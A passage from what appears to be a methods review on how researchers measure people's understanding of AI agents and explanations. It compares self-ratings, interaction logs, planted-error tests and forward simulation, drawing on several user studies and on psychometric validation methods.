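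The number of errors people encounter or catch depends heavily on the AI. The typical developer in Shen and Tamkin's study ran into three errors without AI and one with it, yet the group without AI scored higher on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors helped people learn. If the analyst catches no errors, she may not have been checking or the agent may have made none, so the researcher needs to know how many errors the agent made.

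Logs are often more convincing when they show what somebody did not do. If the analyst accepts changes to 30 formulas two seconds after they appear, she can't have read them all. If she never displays a formula or an explanation, she can only have inferred how the agent calculated the total. Logs can also reveal problems with a study. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, records of copying and pasting showed that 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI had used it. Recordings of a later pilot showed people scrolling between quiz questions to find clues.

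### Which working styles end in understanding

A sequence of events is usually easier to interpret than a single event. Shen and Tamkin described six ways of working after watching recordings of the people who had used AI.

| Way of working | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
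| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The people in the first row and those who had the AI write everything looked almost the same while they were getting their code, but differed in the questions they asked afterwards. A researcher who counted how much code people took from the AI would put them in the same group, even though their average scores were 47 points apart.

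These figures are a good source of hypotheses, but they don't establish that any way of working causes understanding. The groups were very small, and Shen and Tamkin developed the categories from the same sessions whose scores they compared. People also chose how to work, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers. A researcher could test whether asking follow-up questions improves understanding by randomly assigning new participants to ask them about their code or to move straight on.

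Qiao and colleagues found that students who understood more were more likely to look over code after writing or inserting it. The eight higher-scoring students did this 10.8 times on average during the Copilot session, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. The higher-scoring students switched between activities more often in general, which explains part of the difference. But they were also more likely to view code after writing it, doing so 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the others.

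The researchers call this a verification loop, but the recordings show only that people looked at their code, not whether they checked it against what they expected. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that more able students may have been more likely both to verify code and to understand it. A spreadsheet version of this measure would be the share of changed formulas that the analyst goes back to inspect, which a log can record without anyone watching a video.

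Ma and colleagues studied working styles in a task where a plausible result was usually wrong. Their dataset did not record which employees had left, so participants had to build a substitute for that information. Left to itself, the agent tended to build the substitute from the same data it then used to predict it, which made the model's accuracy look excellent but meaningless as a measure. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 had this flaw in their work, and none of the 11 noticed.

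Two researchers classified how each person reviewed the agent's work and whether the session mainly produced understanding or a finished product. One person refused to let the agent implement anything and is not included below.

| Way of reviewing | People | Experts in data science | Sessions ending in understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked over the surface | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Asked questions | 6 | 1 | 3 |
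| Gave critical guidance | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Critical guidance looks like the best style, but only experts used it. A novice told to review critically might not know what to criticise. Asking questions was easier for novices, and of the three people who asked questions and ended their sessions with understanding, two were novices. One of them, a designer, asked good questions about statistical concepts but later couldn't recall the details. The researchers judged both the reviewing style and the outcome from the same sessions, so their impression of one may have influenced the other. They warn against treating these categories as measurements.

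Their other analysis offers somewhat better evidence. Two researchers rated how much each person stayed involved in decisions, from 1 (the agent worked autonomously) to 5 (the person was fully involved). This rating correlated strongly with scores on questions about the work (0.73), but negatively with how complete the work was (−0.59). The researchers left out questions about parts that didn't exist, so people who had built less faced fewer questions, which could have helped some of the more involved participants.

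Before the session, participants had also said how involved they usually stay, but their answers had little relationship to what they did. Novices were on average about one level less involved than they had said, while experts' answers were close to their behaviour. The novices may have behaved differently because the task was unfamiliar. Still, researchers who want to know how people worked should look at the log instead of relying on participants' descriptions.

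Task completion is a particularly poor measure of understanding in this study, because the people who delegated most tended to finish more and understand less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) raises a similar concern about data on AI use at work. These data cover tasks, interactions and immediate outputs, so they capture the use of existing abilities better than the development of new ones.

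### Comparing two systems fairly

A difference between two interfaces' logs may only reflect the different actions they offer, so the researcher should compare events that are possible in both. Clicks on PISTA's Ask button don't qualify, but questions to the agent might. Ulf Kroehne, who works on log data from educational tests, says indicators are comparable if the units of behaviour behind them have the same interpretation.

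Events that look identical in the logs of two interfaces may not be comparable. Suppose one interface displays every new formula in a panel, while the other shows a formula only when the analyst clicks its cell. Both can log "formula on screen", but only the click shows that she wanted to see it. Goldhammer and Zehner hold that people's behaviour is comparable only if the situation evoked it in the same way. One solution is to have everyone finish by reviewing the completed sheet in ordinary Excel for five minutes. All participants then have the same actions available, so the researcher can compare which formulas they choose to inspect.

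The researcher should also count how often people had the opportunity to act. Suppose the agent changes 20 formulas in one interface and the average user inspects 10 of them, while in the other it changes 8 and the average user inspects all 8. The first group inspected more formulas but a smaller share of the changes. In the website study, agent users sent about 6 prompts for the first task and chatbot users about 12. One prompt to the agent could produce code for the whole page, so the difference doesn't mean chatbot users were twice as curious.

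Sometimes a person's actions change how many errors they can catch later. An analyst who corrects the region column early prevents several wrong totals, so an analyst who misses the problem has more errors to catch and might end up with a higher count. The researcher can avoid this by giving everyone the same finished output to review, or by counting all errors with the same cause as one.

Errors that users find need to be counted separately from errors that the tool flags. Suppose 20 people use each of two interfaces to review the same sheet. The sheet contains five known errors, so there are 100 possible discoveries per interface. Interface A automatically flags one of the errors for everyone, and interface B flags none.

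| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| All errors detected | 44 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Errors flagged by the tool | 20 | 0 |
| Errors found by users | 24 | 40 |
| Found by users among the four errors that neither tool flags | 24 of 80 | 24 of 80 |

Interface A does better on the total and interface B does better on the number of errors that users found, but both comparisons are misleading as measures of understanding. Interface A's users had no chance to find the flagged error themselves, and it was easy to find, since 16 of the 20 people using interface B found it. The two groups did equally well on the four errors that everyone had to find unaided.

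The total is still useful to a manager who wants to know how many faulty sheets will get through. A researcher studying understanding can learn from the flags too, by logging what people do after seeing one. An analyst who opens the formula and corrects it herself gives better evidence of understanding than one who clicks "fix". If the tool sometimes flags a correct formula, the researcher can see whether the analyst leaves it alone.

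## Checking the three measures against a test with right answers

Suppose the analyst reads in the agent's summary that the revenue totals leave out refunds, but the formulas count refunds as sales. She opens every formula and sees roughly what she expects. She then gives a long account of how the agent excluded the refunds and rates her understanding at 6 out of 7. Her explanation, rating and log all suggest that she understands the sheet, but all three are misleading because she believed the summary.

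*Dynamics of mental models* (2025) describes a five-week study of how well people understood an autonomous robot in a healthcare centre. When people lacked information about something, they rated their understanding of it higher as they had more contact with the robot, but their actual understanding did not improve. A researcher with only contact logs and self-ratings would have seen both rise and concluded that people were learning.

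A criterion test can reveal such mistakes and show which proxies are worth collecting in a particular setting. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, likewise recommends validating automated scores of AI explanations against people's performance on a specific task.

### Choosing the questions

Each kind of test has its own loophole. The examples below are invented.

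| Kind of test | Example for the revenue sheet | How someone could pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | "What will the agent do with next month's refunds?" | She gives the sensible answer, and the agent happens to do the sensible thing. |
| Factual question | "Which column does the northern total add up?" | She reads it off the screen. |
| "What would change" question | "If this order moved from north to south, which totals would change?" | She knows how any revenue sheet works. |
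| Planted errors | "Find the mistakes in this sheet." | She marks everything that looks odd. |
| Question about missing information | "Was the original list of orders complete?" | She answers "cannot tell" to everything. |

In forward simulation, the score is the share of cases in which the user's prediction matches the AI's output. The AI's output counts as the right answer even if it is wrong, so the analyst earns a point for predicting that the agent will count refunds as sales again. A good test includes cases where the AI is wrong, because when it is right, anyone who can do the task can predict its output without knowing anything about the AI.

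The AI's explanation can also give away the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations in ordinary language could reveal the AI's prediction during the test. Someone who reads "high income supports approval" can predict that the model will approve the loan without understanding the model.

Forward simulation is difficult with agents, because the same agent may handle the same request differently on another run. The researcher can run each case several times and keep only those the agent always handles the same way. It is simpler to ask the user what would change in the finished spreadsheet if a cell were edited, because the formulas are fixed and the researcher can find the right answer by making the edit. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which compares explanation techniques, includes a related test called counterfactual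 simulation, in which the user changes a detail of a case to get a different prediction from the AI.

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) points out that people can pass both kinds of simulation without knowing what a model is for or what its predictions are worth. An analyst could predict every total correctly and still not know that the company needs revenue after refunds. Planted errors can test whether she knows this, since to find them she has to compare the sheet with what it should contain. But the researcher also has to include some sheets without errors and count the correct cells she marks as wrong, because otherwise someone who marks every cell as wrong would get a perfect score.

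Few studies include questions about information that the explanation leaves out. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, gave 316 people explanations of an AI model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Some people saw how much each input had contributed to an applicant's score. Others saw curves showing how the score would change if one input changed. Every question had the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of the ten.

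People who saw the contributions and had no further help got 67.6% of the answerable questions right, but they recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. People who saw the curves recognised 16.4%. The researchers learned how this happens by interviewing nine other people. All nine took a steep curve to mean that an input had mattered a lot to the applicant's current score, which the curve doesn't show.

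Other participants practised with a chatbot that told them when an explanation couldn't answer their question and then gave them one that could. Later, without the chatbot's help, they recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions about contributions and 60.6% of those about curves. Yet they did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand, so a researcher who relied on that rating would have missed the chatbot's main benefit.

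Someone who answered "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60% on this test. Researchers should therefore score the answerable and unanswerable questions separately. In this study, people who used the chatbot also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

### Mixing question types

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test that combined several kinds of question for FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm recommends job vacancies to different groups. The participants were 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers.

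The test had nine items. Factual questions made up 16% of the marks, predictions 36% and free-text explanations 48%. One prediction question asked what would happen to the overall fairness score if one of the four metrics behind it got much worse. A free-text question asked what an overall score of 78% meant and where it came from. People earned half a mark for each of four points: that the score indicates overall fairness, that higher is better, that it includes all four metrics and that it weights them. They lost half a mark for wrong information. Two researchers independently scored a tenth of the free-text answers, and their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.73.

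The median score rose from 39.6% before people used the dashboard to 43.2% afterwards. Everyone took the same test twice, with no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from having seen the questions before. The test was still hard enough to distinguish between people. Self-ratings correlated only weakly with the later test scores (0.26), and usage logs did not correlate with them.

### Guessing

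Multiple-choice questions are quick to mark, but people can get them right by luck. If someone knows the answers to a share p of the questions and guesses blindly among k options on the rest, their expected score is:

s = p + (1 − p)/k

Solving for p gives an estimate of what they know:

p = (s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A score of 60% therefore suggests that the person knows about 47% of the answers if each question has four options, but only 20% if the questions are true-or-false. The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess at random, but they can often rule out one or two options, so their guesses are right more often than chance.

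Verheyden and colleagues tested how much the question format matters by asking about one of their metrics, the impact ratio, in two ways. Before using the dashboard, 40 of the 70 people picked the correct meaning of an impact ratio of 0.75 from a list. Then 16 of those 40 scored zero when asked to define the metric in their own words, with the list still on the screen.

The researchers conclude that recognising an answer is easier than producing one. But 11 of the 30 people who missed the multiple-choice question got full marks for their definition. The definition required only the general idea, for example that the metric compares a group with the most privileged one, whereas the multiple-choice question required people to work out what 0.75 meant. So guessing probably explains only some of the mismatch between the two scores.

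Some people guess even when "I don't know" is an option. Four people wrote that they didn't know what the impact ratio was, but three of them had just picked a definition from the list. Asking for a short reason after each choice adds marking work but makes lucky guesses easier to spot.

### Whether to announce the test

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) cites experiments in which people who handed mental work to a tool did worse on a surprise memory test. The harm almost disappeared when people knew about the test but still had to use the tool.

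Researchers can give a surprise test to measure what people pick up while working, or announce the test to measure what they can learn when they try. The better choice depends on the job. An analyst who approves sheets already has a reason to check them, so the researcher should tell her that she will have to approve the sheet, but not what questions will follow.

A test can surprise people only once, which is a problem if each person uses two interfaces. Oertel and colleagues avoided this by having people finish all their programming before any test. They told participants the study was about code quality, efficiency and how developers interact with AI tools, and revealed its real aim at the end.

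### Predicting an AI from better and worse explanations

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected all the data needed to compare explanations and self-ratings with a test that has right answers. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and showed them wiggly curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. A curve belonged to class A if it had a peak in one short stretch, and to class B if it had a valley there. The stretch was in a different place on each curve, and the rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size.

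The AI's explanation was a coloured band highlighting part of the curve. It showed where to look but not whether to look for a peak or a valley, so people had to work out the rule themselves. There was no real AI, and the researchers had generated the curves and their classes, so they knew exactly why each curve belonged to its class and how accurate each explanation was.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four levels of accuracy. At the highest level, the band was over the right stretch. At the other levels, they shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. Everyone predicted the class of each of 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each prediction, then predicted 20 more without seeing the answers. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

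| Overlap with the right stretch | People | Average accuracy on the test | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so people in the bottom two groups learned very little. The difference between these two groups was negligible. The difference between the top two was inconclusive, because the true effect of the 85% overlap could plausibly range from a drop of 15 percentage points to a gain of about 2.

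With fully correct explanations, some people predicted very well while others stayed near chance, a split the averages don't show. Twenty-three of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, which would happen only about 0.6% of the time by guessing. Of those 23, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern.

A researcher who scored only explanations would have concluded that nearly half of the best predictors did not understand the AI. The reverse mistake was rarer, since 12 of the 14 people who named the right rule also predicted well. This fits Duncker's advice that a verbal report is reliable mainly for what it contains. But with 85% overlap, only 8 of the 17 people who named the right rule predicted that well, perhaps partly because knowing the rule helps less when the band is in the wrong place.

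Baer and colleagues suggest several explanations for the mismatch. People may have learned which shapes under the band went with which class without forming an accurate idea of the AI's rule. Or they may have known the rule but struggled to put an abstract pattern into words. The coding was also imperfect, since the two coders agreed on 86.5% of the answers (a kappa of 0.745) and a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct even if the person hadn't fully grasped the rule. Follow-up interviews, or tests on new curves without the coloured band to rely on, could help to separate these possibilities.

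Participants also rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, including one about whether they understood how the AI works. The ratings correlated strongly with one another, at 0.65 to 0.83, but their correlations with prediction accuracy averaged 0.24 or less across the four groups. These correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43 in the group with fully correct explanations and mostly close to zero in the other groups. In the group with 55% overlap, where almost nobody could predict the AI, 37% still agreed that they understood how it works.

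Part of this drop is statistical. On 20 two-way questions, pure guessing produces scores with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Scores in the 55% group had a standard deviation of 0.125, so most of the differences between people there could be luck, which no rating can predict. But this doesn't explain the 85% group, where scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.179, and most ratings still had almost no relationship with accuracy.

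Baer and colleagues also split the people with fully correct explanations by their test scores. Self-ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.21 to 0.33 among the 23 good predictors, and the correlations were near zero among the other 28. The researchers urge caution because both subgroups are small and splitting people by test score distorts the correlations. If the pattern is real, ratings are least informative about people who explain the system correctly but don't predict it well, who are the people a researcher would most want to identify.

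### Finding errors planted in code

Oertel and colleagues used planted errors to study how well people understood code they had written with and without AI. Their 35 participants included students, academic staff and professional developers. Each person completed one short programming task alone and another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third.

The experimenter then inserted four errors into each of the person's two programs and five into a program they had never seen, which was for the third task. The numbers differed so that people couldn't stop once they had found the number they expected. The errors included adding one to a value, reversing a condition and swapping a plus for a minus. The code still compiled, so people had to spot mistakes in its logic, without using any other resources.

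| | Own code | AI-assisted code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time until they submitted | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated seconds per error found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Correct code marked as an error | 3 of 127 marks | 4 of 116 marks | 17 of 134 marks |

People understood AI-assisted code much better than unseen code and somewhat less well than their own. The chatbot also saved them about ten minutes of programming, far more than the extra half-minute they spent looking for errors. But they missed more errors in the AI-assisted code, and the programs were only one method long.

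Memory explains some of these results. People said they found 59.3% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in the AI-assisted code. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured recall as well as comprehension. This matters for the analyst, who didn't write the agent's formulas and so has little to remember.

After programming and before searching for errors, 33 of the participants rated their understanding of both of their programs from 1 to 5. Each extra point was associated with about 20% less time per error found, adjusting for programming skill and experience. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about 1% to 35%.

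But 18 of the 33 people gave both programs the same rating. Twelve rated their own code higher and three rated the AI-assisted code higher. The scale may have hidden some differences. Twenty-four people gave their own code the top rating of 5, and 17 gave the AI-assisted code a 5, so those 17 could not have rated their own code higher. At the end of the study, everyone interviewed said they generally understand generated code less well than their own. By then they knew what the study was about, which may have influenced their answers.

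The main measure, time per error found, can also favor people who stop early. Someone who finds two easy errors in 20 seconds and stops averages 10 seconds per error, while someone who finds all four in a minute averages 15. The first person scores better despite finding half as many errors. Confident people may stop sooner, so the link between self-ratings and speed doesn't establish that people with higher self-ratings found more errors. Researchers who use planted errors should compare self-ratings with the share of errors found as well as with time.

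### Why ratings were more informative for the programmers

Self-ratings gave some indication of performance throughout Oertel and colleagues' study, but in Baer and colleagues' study they did so only when the explanations were fully correct. The most likely reason is that people judge their understanding partly by how familiar something feels. Familiarity helped the programmers because remembering their own code made the errors easier to find, but it didn't help people who had seen 40 coloured curves and still didn't know the rule.

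The FairAware study supports this explanation. People who said they were comfortable with fairness metrics rated their understanding much higher (a correlation of 0.51) but did only slightly better on the test (0.20). If ratings mainly reflect familiarity, they should predict test scores best when familiarity also helps people answer the questions.

Programmers could also judge their code by something other than the AI's explanation, because they had run it and knew that it passed the researchers' tests. People shown a misplaced coloured band learned during practice that their predictions were often wrong, but they couldn't tell whether they or the explanation were at fault. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes another task with a visible result, a game scored by the number of discs a player holds. People's ratings of their success correlated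 with their actual scores at 0.41.

People can judge a visible result well without understanding the task, though. In the disc game, people who did better with AI help tended to do worse in later rounds without it (a correlation of −0.31). They could be right about how well they had played and still have learned little about the game.

The two studies also differ in ways unrelated to what people understood. The programmers rated their understanding of a particular program before the test, while the people with the curves rated explanations in general after theirs. One study measured speed and the other accuracy. The difference in results may be smaller than it looks, since the ratings in Baer and colleagues' fully correct group were moderately informative too. A researcher could learn more by giving programmers accurate and inaccurate AI explanations of the same code, with the same rating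 question and the same planted errors.

### Whether the tests predict real decisions

Someone can do well on a criterion test and still behave differently at work. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared forward simulation with the decisions an AI was supposed to help people make. They call forward simulation a "proxy task" because it stands in for the real task.

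Their participants looked at photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its judgement with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, people made the judgement themselves after seeing the AI's recommendation, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation.

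| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Accuracy of people's own decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy of people's own decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |

Forward simulation showed no difference between the explanations, but people who made real decisions caught far more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals than when they saw the lists. These people still preferred the lists, trusted them more and rated their understanding about the same with both. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

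They think the tasks differ because people have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but can ignore the explanation and accept the recommendation when making a decision. When 11 other people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as did the people who had predicted the AI's answers. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. But most of the 11 were graduate students, so the difference from the earlier decision-makers could also come from who took part.

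*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) cites these experiments as evidence that forward simulation does not predict how well explanations help people with a real task. The data support a narrower conclusion, that forward simulation missed a difference that would matter to anyone choosing between the two kinds of explanation tested. The experiments compared only those two kinds, and different people did each task, so we can't tell whether a person who predicts the AI well also catches its mistakes.

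A newer study supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) had 274 people do both tasks. For each of 12 photographs, people identified the bird, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Later they predicted the AI's suggestions for four new photographs. Some people saw only the AI's suggestion, while others also saw highlighted parts of the picture, similar birds or both.

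Seeing similar birds seemed to help people predict the AI, but it also made them more likely to accept its mistakes. When people had the right answer and the AI then suggested a wrong one, they kept their answer 89% of the time on average without explanations, 79% with similar birds, and 73% with both similar birds and highlighting. In the study of meals, examples had helped people catch mistakes, so even the direction of the effect depends on the task. Four predictions per person are also too few to show who understood the AI well.

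In a study by Verheyden and colleagues, 42 of 70 participants correctly identified the group that the algorithm treated worst. Only the time people spent on the task predicted who would succeed; test scores and self-ratings did not. The dashboard displayed the scores of the worst-treated groups, so people could find the answer without understanding the metrics. The test may therefore have measured understanding well enough, even though its scores didn't predict success on the task.

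Criterion tests sometimes track practical performance. Wu and colleagues' diagram of an agent's steps improved people's answers about the process and their judgements of whether the agent had succeeded. In Balepur and colleagues' study, weaker answers to questions about people's own code were associated with less success in extending it. Baer and colleagues defend forward simulation as a minimum requirement, since explanations that don't help people predict an AI in a simple setting are unlikely to improve real decisions. The study of meals fits that view, because explanations that did equally well on the simple test differed in practice.

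Rong and colleagues call for simplified tasks with a verified connection to real ones. Until researchers verify that connection for spreadsheet agents, the safest main test is one that closely resembles the analyst's job. She would receive several finished sheets, some with planted errors, and either approve each one or send it back. As at work, nobody would tell her that a sheet contained an error. If she approved a faulty sheet, the researcher could ask her what would happen to the northern total if a customer returned an order. A right answer would suggest that she understood the formula but hadn't checked it against what the company needed, and a wrong answer would suggest that she hadn't understood it.

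## Combining the measures and reading their disagreements

Suppose a researcher has a self-rating, an explanation score, a log and a test score for each analyst. All four measures have flaws. Combining them tends to cancel out the flaws if they have different causes, but can make a wrong conclusion look more certain if they share a cause.

### The case for triangulation

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) compares relying on one measure to looking into a room with one eye from a fixed spot. Rooms of many different shapes could look the same from there, and a second viewpoint rules out most of them. Likewise, a high self-rating could come from understanding, general confidence or a habit of agreeing with statements. If the analyst also finds planted errors, understanding becomes the more likely cause, because confidence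 doesn't help anyone find them.

Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by very similar methods, and validity is agreement between attempts that use very different methods. If the analyst gives similar answers to two similar rating questions, that is mostly evidence of reliability. Agreement between her ratings and her test score is better evidence of validity.

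Webb, Campbell and colleagues (1966), in *Unobtrusive Measures*, criticize social scientists for relying on interviews and questionnaires alone. One alternative they describe is measuring floor wear at a Chicago museum, where the tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks needed replacing every six weeks while tiles elsewhere lasted for years. Visitors might praise an exhibit in an interview to please the researcher, but that wouldn't affect the wear on the tiles. The tiles may also wear faster because children shuffle about while they wait for an egg to hatch. If the interviews and the floor wear both suggest that the chicks are popular, neither politeness nor shuffling can easily explain the agreement.

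The methods being combined must have different weaknesses. Webb and colleagues also want researchers to give more weight to measures that are more independent and have less error. They quote the remark that if there were dog tracks in the mud, nobody would believe a hundred witnesses who swore that no dog had passed. By the same logic, a hundred rating questions should not outweigh one good test of understanding.

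The sociologist Norman Denzin extended triangulation to include combining different data sources, researchers and theories. He later saw it as an alternative to validation, a way to get a deeper picture of something no method captures objectively. That view may suit an open-ended study of how analysts work with agents, but a researcher who has to say whether analysts can catch errors still needs to know which measures to trust.

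### What averaging removes and what it leaves

A simple model shows when combining measures helps:

score = (weight × understanding) + bias + noise

A score's weight is how strongly it responds to understanding. Bias pushes scores in a consistent direction, while noise varies unpredictably, for example because someone was tired or misread a question. Averaging three scores with independent noise of the same size reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√3, or about 58%, of that in a single score. If all three scores have the same bias, the average has it too.

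Suppose two interfaces leave people with the same understanding, but one displays the agent's rationale beside every step. The rationales raise scores on each of the three proxies by 0.3 points on a common scale, and the noise in each proxy has a standard deviation of 0.9. The bias is a third of the noise in a single proxy. Averaging the proxies reduces the noise to 0.52 but leaves the bias at 0.3. Averaging therefore makes a researcher more likely to report a difference in understanding that doesn't exist.

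Rationales could plausibly raise all three measures without improving understanding. They give people phrases to repeat in their explanations, make the sheet feel familiar, which raises self-ratings, and give people more to open and ask about, which adds events to the log. In the PISTA study by Sabouri and colleagues, 14 of the 16 participants said the agent's reasoning was more visible than with the baseline. Their self-ratings and explanation scores rose together, which could mean that visible reasoning helped them understand the sheet or that it raised both scores without doing so.

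Correlations between the measures can't reveal this kind of bias. If an interface raises everyone's scores by the same amount, the people who scored highest before still score highest, so the correlations within each group stay the same. A researcher could therefore find excellent agreement in both groups and still draw the wrong conclusion about the interfaces. A criterion test taken with the rationales hidden would help. So would a third interface with equally long but uninformative rationales, like those Shymanski and colleagues wrote for their retirement task. If the proxies rise just as much with these rationales, better understanding is probably not the reason.

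Other biases vary from person to person. Someone who is confident and talkative may give high ratings and long explanations whatever the interface. This makes the two measures correlate, and a researcher could mistake the correlation for evidence that both measure understanding.

### The multitrait-multimethod table

To detect such biases, Campbell and Fiske measure at least two qualities, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations. They arrange the correlations in a square table, with each measure's reliability on the diagonal.

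Suppose a researcher measures understanding and trust with a questionnaire and an interaction log. The questionnaire includes the statements "I know how the agent calculated the totals" and "I trust the totals". The researcher also takes one sign of each from the log. For understanding, it is the share of totals that each person traced back to the orders. For trust, it is the share of later jobs that the person let the agent finish without asking to approve its steps. The table lists the six possible pairs of these four measures, with two invented sets of results.

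| Pair of measures | What they share | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (rating) and understanding (log) | Quality | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Trust (rating) and trust (log) | Quality | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Understanding (rating) and trust (rating) | Method | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Understanding (log) and trust (log) | Method | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Understanding (rating) and trust (log) | Neither | 0.10 | 0.18 |
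| Trust (rating) and understanding (log) | Neither | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Campbell and Fiske propose four checks:

1. Two measures of the same quality should correlate clearly above zero.
2. They should correlate more strongly than measures that share neither quality nor method.
3. They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different qualities that share a method.
4. The qualities should be related in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. This check needs at least three qualities, because two have only one relationship.

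Study A passes the three checks that apply to it. In study B, people's ratings of understanding correlate strongly with their ratings of trust (0.70) but only weakly with what they did to understand the sheet (0.15). The questionnaire may be measuring how much people like the agent. The log has a similar problem, perhaps because both of its indicators depend on how fast people work. A researcher who had collected only the questionnaire might have reported that understanding builds trust.

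Understanding and trust may actually be related, so some correlation between them is not a flaw in the questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske therefore suggest including qualities that should be independent. For example, the researcher could ask how attractive the sheet looks. If those ratings also correlate at 0.70 with ratings of understanding, the questionnaire does not separate understanding from other qualities well.

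Real results often look like study B. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalyse, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. The ratings for different qualities correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but ratings of a quality correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same quality. Classmates apparently rated each quality according to their general opinion of the child.

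Campbell and Fiske found that most studies of their time had measured either one quality by two methods or several qualities by one. Such designs are still common. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of AI translation, used only ratings to measure trust and how human-like the AI seemed. The researchers compared correlations between questions about different qualities with correlations between questions about the same quality. The ratio was 0.871, where 1 would mean the two sets of questions were indistinguishable. Common upper limits for treating two qualities as distinct are 0.85 and 0.90, so the result met only the looser one. A further statistical test favoured treating them as distinct. Because the study measured both qualities by the same method, nobody can tell how much of the overlap came from the questionnaire.

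Few studies of trust in agents use a second method alongside self-reports. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on agents that people may find uncanny, counts 46 studies that relied entirely on self-reports and seven that also looked at decisions or behaviour. In five of those seven, people responded to hypothetical scenarios or static images rather than interacting with an agent.

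### Reliability, correction and sample size

Averaging the three proxies gives a fairly noisy score if they agree only weakly. Suppose each pair correlates at 0.24, about the highest average correlation that Baer and colleagues found between self-ratings and prediction accuracy. For k equally good measures with an average correlation of r, the reliability of their average is:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) = (3 × 0.24) / (1 + 2 × 0.24) ≈ 0.49

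About half the variation in the average would come from something the measures share, and the rest would be specific to one measure or due to chance. The formula can't show whether the shared part is understanding or a common bias such as talkativeness. To reach a reliability of 0.80 at this level of agreement, the researcher would need 13 measures. It is usually easier to improve each measure, for example by asking about three outputs instead of one.

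Noise also makes correlations look weaker than they are. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, give the standard formula, which a researcher can rearrange to estimate the correlation without noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If self-ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and explanation scores have a reliability of 0.6, correcting an observed correlation of 0.24 for measurement error gives 0.24 / √(0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.35, which is still modest. If the two measured exactly the same thing with these reliabilities, the observed correlation should be about 0.69.

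The corrected correlation depends on the assumed reliabilities. In the study by Sarne and colleagues, scores from two examinations of the same students correlated at only 0.31. If explanation scores had a reliability of 0.31 instead of 0.6, the corrected correlation would be 0.48. Researchers should therefore estimate reliability from their own data and report both the corrected and uncorrected correlations. Correcting the correlation doesn't make any individual's score more accurate.

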